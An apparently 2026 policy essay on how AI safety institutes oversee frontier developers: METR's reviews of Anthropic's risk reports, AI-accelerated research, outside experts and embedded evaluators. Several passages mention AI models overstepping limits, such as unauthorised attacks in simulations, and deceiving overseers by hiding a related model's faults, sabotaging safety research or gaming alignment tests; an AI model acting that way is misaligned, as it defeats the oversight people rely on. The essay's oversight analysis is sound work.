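Testers can find out what a finished model does, but not much about how the developer made it. They do not see the training data, the failed experiments, the stronger unreleased models that a company uses internally, or how much of the research AI did. AISI's *Technical primer* describes companies' agents writing and running code, repairing research systems and carrying out experiments, while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. If AI eventually did all of this without people, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement.

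Outsiders may notice that models are improving faster, but they can't learn why from test scores. A company might have bought more chips, hired better people, or handed more research to its models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent several months investigating this at Anthropic with deep access to the company. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted part of the public version of the findings, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

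### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about these developments. They said they "remain highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes the letter at length, and *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds their view that recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months".

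The institute's own work supports some of the letter much better than the rest. The public evidence suggests roughly this division:

| Claim | Where most of the evidence comes from | AISI's own? |
|---|---|---|
| Models complete longer and longer cyber tasks by themselves | AISI's tests | Yes |
| Current safety techniques have significant limitations | AISI's attacks on safeguards and monitors, and other research | Largely |
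| Companies use AI to build their next models, and this speeds up development | The companies, and investigators they let in | Mostly not |
| Capabilities could outrun oversight | A judgement based on all of the above | A forecast |

The cyber result is solid, but it covers only one subject. A model that can work on a hacking challenge for longer can probably do more research too, though the test doesn't measure that. The directors also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI is well placed to make this claim because its staff attack such techniques as their job and would be among the first to hear of one that withstood attack.

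The institute has to rely mostly on other people's evidence about the speed of research inside companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* records that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far the automation of AI research could go. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter, what they were seeing in their own research. The question was sensible, but it also suggests how much the government depends on the companies for the answer.

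The directors warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was already under way. For example, suppose an institute tests one leading model every three months, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every five months. Each new model should then manage tasks about 1.5 times as long as the last one. If progress suddenly became twice as fast, the next model would manage tasks 2.3 times as long. That is about 1.5 times what the testers expected, and they could reasonably put it down to chance if individual models often differ from the trend by that much. After three such models, the result would be 3.5 times what they expected, and hard to dismiss. But nine months would have passed, and models would be managing tasks 12 times as long as when the acceleration began.

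The directors stated their uncertainty plainly and did not present a forecast as a measurement, even though an institute that studies a danger has some interest in having people take it seriously. A less competent body would probably have repeated the companies' predictions or waited for proof.

### AI tools for overseers

If AI makes developers' researchers more productive, it should also help the people who examine their models, and reading is an obvious place to start. One run on AISI's cyber range can use 100 million tokens. Even if only one token in a hundred were worth reading, ten runs would leave about 7.5 million words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute 500 hours.

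AISI has released several tools that help with parts of this problem. Inspect Scout analyses the records of what agents did, and Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check interpretations of it against the original record. A third, optstop, ends a series of runs once the estimate is precise enough, leaving more computing power for less certain results. In July 2026 AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the configuration of their research platform.

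The benefit of such tools is harder to measure. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, but Anthropic is a developer with enormous computing resources. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, though the total does not show how many they would have found without it. Neither figure measures how much more a model tester can do with such tools.

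The gain from AI tools depends on how much of the job they can take over. If testers spend 40% of their time reading transcripts, and a tool makes this ten times faster, the team can do about 56% more work. Even a tool that made reading instantaneous would add only 67%. The remaining time goes on choosing what to test, building the test, deciding what the result means and discussing it with the developer. AI can help with these tasks too, but the tester still has to know enough to reject a bad suggestion.

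The best of these models come from the companies that the institute examines, so a company could limit access to the tool as well as to the model under test. If the institute sends its test material to a developer's servers, it also has to trust the company not to learn from it. A model that reads transcripts of a closely related model may share its blind spots, much as a supplier's former employees may share those of their old colleagues. It might even hide the related model's faults, and AISI already studies whether models would sabotage safety research.

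Using one company's model to check another's avoids some of this. An institute could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that no data leaves the building. By AISI's measure, such a model would be four to seven months behind the best, at least for cyber work, but that seems acceptable for reading confidential transcripts. Staff should also test the tool by planting known examples of cheating in old transcripts. If it found 45 out of 50, its true detection rate for such examples would probably lie between 79% and 96%. But a capable model may cheat in ways that nobody thought to plant, so people would still need to read some transcripts.

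### Does the gap have to widen?

There is a strong argument that governments can't keep up. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, predicts that within a year or two AI will raise each leading company's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff and an institute has 100, a ratio of 30 to one. If AI gave the company the equivalent of 300,000 staff and the institute the equivalent of 1,000, the ratio would rise to 300 to one. Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, said in May 2026 that "the relative speed of the technology" compared with governments kept her up at night, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

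However, a hundred times the labour may not produce a hundred times the progress, because experiments also need chips and time. METR's estimate of a doubling is large but far below a hundredfold. An institute also does not have to reproduce a company's research. AISI had far fewer people than OpenAI but found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours.

A public body could concentrate on a few dangerous abilities and track them well. Ministers mainly need to know whether a model can help someone attack a power grid or make a virus, and these questions stay much the same from one release to the next. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests in areas critical to national security and public safety, and such a series becomes more useful with each new model tested. This approach looks sustainable for some time for hacking, because the institute can check whether an attack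 worked even if nobody on its staff could have carried it out.

Biological abilities are harder to test because nobody will make a dangerous virus to see whether a model's instructions work. Testers have to judge the instructions themselves, which gets harder as the model's knowledge overtakes theirs. The list of abilities to test can also miss dangers. In September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. A test of hacking skill alone would not have revealed this, because the finding concerns how the model tends to behave. Some of the institute's staff therefore need time to look for dangers that are not on the list.

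The approach works worst for the danger the directors stressed in their letter, because no one outside a company can test how quickly AI is speeding up its research. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" this research through international coordination. IFP wants national AI institutes to work together on ways of verifying it. In September a UK Parliament committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient. For this question, they probably are not. Two or three specialists with a legal right to examine how a company runs its research would probably learn more about the speed-up than fifty who could only test the finished models.

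## Relying on outside experts

To examine a company's research, an AI institute can supplement its own staff with experts from testing firms, non-profit evaluators, universities, other governments and even the companies it examines. Like a nuclear regulator that uses a technical support organisation, it remains responsible for what it tells ministers, whoever did the analysis.

| Source of help | Who does the work | Who pays | Who judges the result | What must stay in-house |
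|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing firm | The firm | The institute, or the firm under a joint research agreement | The institute | Someone who can write the specification and check a sample |
| Independent evaluator | The evaluator | Donors, in METR's case | The evaluator, then its readers | Someone who can spot what the evaluator did not see |
| Academic panel | Part-time academics | The government that appoints them | Officials | Someone who can investigate a warning |
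| Emergency reserve | Specialists on call | The government | Permanent staff | A core team that can direct the reserve |
| Another country's institute | That institute | Mostly the other government | The institute that receives the help | Someone who can repeat part of the work |
| Company credits and computing | The public body's own staff | The company | The public body | The money and skill to switch suppliers |
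| Experts inside companies | Evaluators or officials | Donors or the government | The experts, then the government | Someone who can read the confidential findings |

In most of these arrangements, someone other than the institute pays for the work, so the institute cannot withhold payment if it is bad, as a buyer could. It can only refuse to use the result, which requires staff who can recognize bad work.

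### A chemistry test from Scale AI

In October 2026 Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for AI models, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, the first product of its partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem has 600 questions on "dual-use" chemistry, meaning chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly; the best answered about 67% correctly. Even when models identified a question as possibly dual-use, they usually answered it.

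The partnership is a joint research agreement. American law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and facilities to such an agreement but not pay its partner, so Scale presumably covered its own costs. This arrangement suits CAISSI's small budget. But Scale also sells testing to governments and companies, and its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar tests in other subjects. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. None of this shows that DualChem is biased, but CAISSI should know how Scale separates this work from its work for developers.

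Fenkell thinks the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. For that, CAISSI needs at least one good chemist. At an hour per question, a chemist could check the answers to a random sample of 60 of the 600 questions in about eight working days. If 5% of all the answers were wrong, the sample would contain at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time. The chemist could not have written all 600 questions in that time, so an agency can check outside work with fewer in-house experts than it would need to do the work itself.

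Deciding what the scores mean is harder. A model that scores 67% might be a useful chemistry tutor or a danger to the public, depending on which questions it answers correctly and how much a novice could do with the answers. Scale can measure this, but the government has to decide how much help is too much. CAISSI did make one important choice itself, which was to test chemistry.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

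The best public example of outside challenge in AI comes from METR, the non-profit that also investigated the pace of research at Anthropic. Anthropic publishes reports, similar to safety cases, arguing that the risks from its models are acceptable. The *Risk Report* (2026) bases its section on misaligned models, those with aims their developer did not intend, on eight claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm.

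Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

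So METR accepted the conclusion but little of the argument for it, and the difference will matter more as models improve. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, a 1% chance that a misaligned model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The overall risk is then 0.1%. If the next model is much more capable and the 1% becomes 50%, the risk rises to 5%, even though the safeguards and training are no worse. Reassurance that depends on a model's limited capability therefore has to be established again for each more capable model.

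The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could notice conclusions that the evidence did not support, but they had little chance of noticing evidence that Anthropic had left out of both versions. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

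Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. That counts in Anthropic's favour, because the review is unflattering. But a right of veto can leave readers with a misleading impression even if companies seldom use it. If four of ten reviews are harsh and companies block two of those, readers will see two harsh reviews out of eight, or 25% instead of 40%.

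METR's reviews can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

### What a government reader would need

A minister who reads only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of what is useful in METR's October review. The minister's advisers would need to know which models it covered, because METR published it three months after the July cut-off. They would also need the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which AISI could request and the EU AI Office could demand. Someone would then have to judge whether METR interpreted the examples correctly, which takes much the same expertise as writing the review.

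Giving reviewers deeper access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. In October the reviewers had seen one document, and they published their whole review. For two further reviews, published in November, Anthropic showed METR a private version of the risk report and a great deal of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping other developers, which removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

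*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what the public can miss. Anthropic's public report put the speed-up in its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording sounded more certain than Anthropic was, though it was not false.

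METR had negotiated the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings relied on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A government institute could use this list to ask for the missing material in confidence. Governments have a strong reason to have their own specialists even when good outside evaluators exist, because companies will never publish everything and somebody accountable to the public should see the rest.

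Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders are ready to "audit" AI companies. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with settled rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and AI companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could check. A model may also do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra is right that a review like METR's is an expert opinion and not a certificate. But reviewers can still expose weak arguments without an agreed standard, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's evidence could not rule out misalignment.

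Comparing companies should help such standards develop. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator who has seen the precautions at four companies can tell when one company's are unusually weak, which that company's staff might not know.

An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An institute that shares secret tests with an outside evaluator therefore needs someone who can judge the evaluator's security.

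### Academic panels and other institutes

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts who are independent of AI developers. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it thinks a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. It can also advise the office on which models to treat as systemic risks and help it develop tests. The European Commission can respond to an alert by evaluating the model, and it can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation.

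A panel is good at noticing dangers, because its members work in many fields and do not have to agree with the office's priorities. It is less suited to long investigations. If 60 experts each gave 20 days a year, they would supply 1,200 days of work, about as much as six full-time staff. The independence rule also excludes many of the people who know the newest models best. The AI Office therefore needs staff who can turn a panel member's warning into a precise question for a developer and recognise an evasive answer.

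Other governments' institutes can share test results, software and staff, and they have nothing to sell. In November 2026 the British prime minister offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. A country with five specialists could hardly build a realistic hacking test by itself, but it could run AISI's test on a model and check whether its result matches AISI's.

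Help from another government can stop for political reasons. An institute that had relied on CAISSI's public reports would now have to do without them. Borrowed tests can also spread mistakes. If ten countries run the same faulty test, their results will agree but be wrong. An institute that borrows a test should therefore change part of it now and then, or write a small test of its own.

### Specialists on call

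An emergency might require more people than any institute employs. In November 2025, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) proposed a US reserve of outside experts in *Building AI Surge Capacity*. The paper argues that employing hundreds of permanent specialists at market pay would cost far too much and would probably be illegal under existing pay limits. AI also changes so fast that the most current knowledge is usually outside government, and a reserve would let the government call on different people as the threats change.

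Ordinary hiring is much too slow when the government needs outside experts urgently. Even the faster federal routes routinely take three to six months, and a top-level security clearance can take six months to more than a year. LawAI proposes that the government vet and clear expert reservists in advance, train them in joint exercises, and protect their jobs as it does for military reservists. The government could also pay firms a retainer to make their experts available at once.

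The saving could be large. At $500,000 each, 200 permanent specialists would cost $100 million a year, ten times CAISSI's budget. If the same 200 people instead trained for ten days a year at $2,000 a day, they would cost $4 million in a year without an emergency. Adding 20 permanent staff at $250,000 each would bring the total to $9 million.

A reserve of specialists would need those permanent staff, because someone has to notice the emergency, know which specialists to call and tell them what to do. Reservists, like other outside experts, are of little use if staff ask them the wrong questions. AISI's staff contained their own incident in July 2026 within about an hour of discovering it, which a reserve that takes two days to assemble could not have done. LawAI itself warns that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge specialists quickly, and it also calls permanent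 capacity important.

A reserve may also shrink when the government needs it most. LawAI points out that employers may not want to lend people during a crisis that affects them too. Suppose 120 of 200 reservists work for AI companies, and someone steals a model from one of those companies. The other companies would probably keep their security staff to protect their own models, and the affected company's employees would have a conflict of interest. The government might be left with the 80 reservists who work elsewhere, whose knowledge is likely to be less current. A reserve should therefore be several times as large as the team the government expects to need and should not draw too heavily on any one company.

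### Credits and computing power from the companies

Companies also let public bodies use their technology. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will initially work on detecting biological threats and speeding up vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will contribute £100 million. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

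Stan (2026) notes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that up to two-thirds of the £300 million is help from the companies rather than money, and that the government has not said how many years its own share covers. The companies' help is still valuable because the lab's scientists will be able to use some of the best models without worrying about the bill, and the companies' engineers can show them how to get good results.

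But the lab can't use credits to pay salaries or buy a competitor's model. Its scientists will design their methods around the models they can use for free, and those methods may not work as well with other models. If the credits ran out, replacing them at their stated value to continue at the same rate would cost up to twice the government's contribution. Either company could then decide what to charge or whether to renew its offer.

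The lab's first projects do not involve judging OpenAI or Anthropic, so the conflict of interest is smaller than it would be at AISI. But it could grow, because the lab's remit includes biological risks that AI creates. A scientist there might find that a sponsor's model helps people make a dangerous virus, and would then have to publish that result and embarrass the company whose credits fund the next experiment. The lab could reduce this problem by keeping enough cash for its most important work and regularly repeating some of that work with another company's model.

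Computing power usually creates less dependence than model credits, because the same chips can run many different models. Stan reports that the AI chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing power to British AI safety research that month. If the researchers can choose what to run on it, they can at least avoid relying on the companies whose models they test.

### Experts inside the companies

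On 30 November 2026 the prime minister called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. He did not say whether those experts would work inside the companies, but working inside them is probably the only way to see how a company trains its models and uses them internally.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR employees are involved and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can still require them to redact certain sensitive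 findings.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only as much authority as the company allows it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

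These ties would disqualify an accountant, but they did not stop METR from publishing a severe review in October. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked, although doing so in public would be embarrassing. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, and an American nuclear plant cannot remove its resident inspectors. The nuclear regulator has long stationed these inspectors at plants and moved them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

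A law could give embedded experts a right to stay and to report what they find to the government. Some of them could then be the institute's own staff. If AISI placed two people in each of four companies for two years at a time, eight of its technical staff would be away at any time, and about four a year would return knowing how frontier models are made. The companies would get to know them well and might offer them jobs, so AISI should not let them judge their host company's models alone.

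### A short test

The five abilities of an intelligent customer suggest five questions for telling the use of outside experts from dependence on them:

1. Did the institute's own staff decide that the work was necessary, or did a supplier suggest it?
2. Could they explain the specification, and did they change anything in it?
3. Did they decide what result would worry them before they saw the results?
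4. Could they see the method and the raw data while there was still time to object?
5. Could they find a serious error, refuse the work, and get it done some other way?

An institute can answer no to one or two of the first four questions and still be a reasonable customer, especially in a rare subject it is only starting to learn. If it answers no to the last question, it depends on its outside experts, however good they are. Staff who have never rejected any outside work may not know the answer to that question until a colleague tests them with a planted error.
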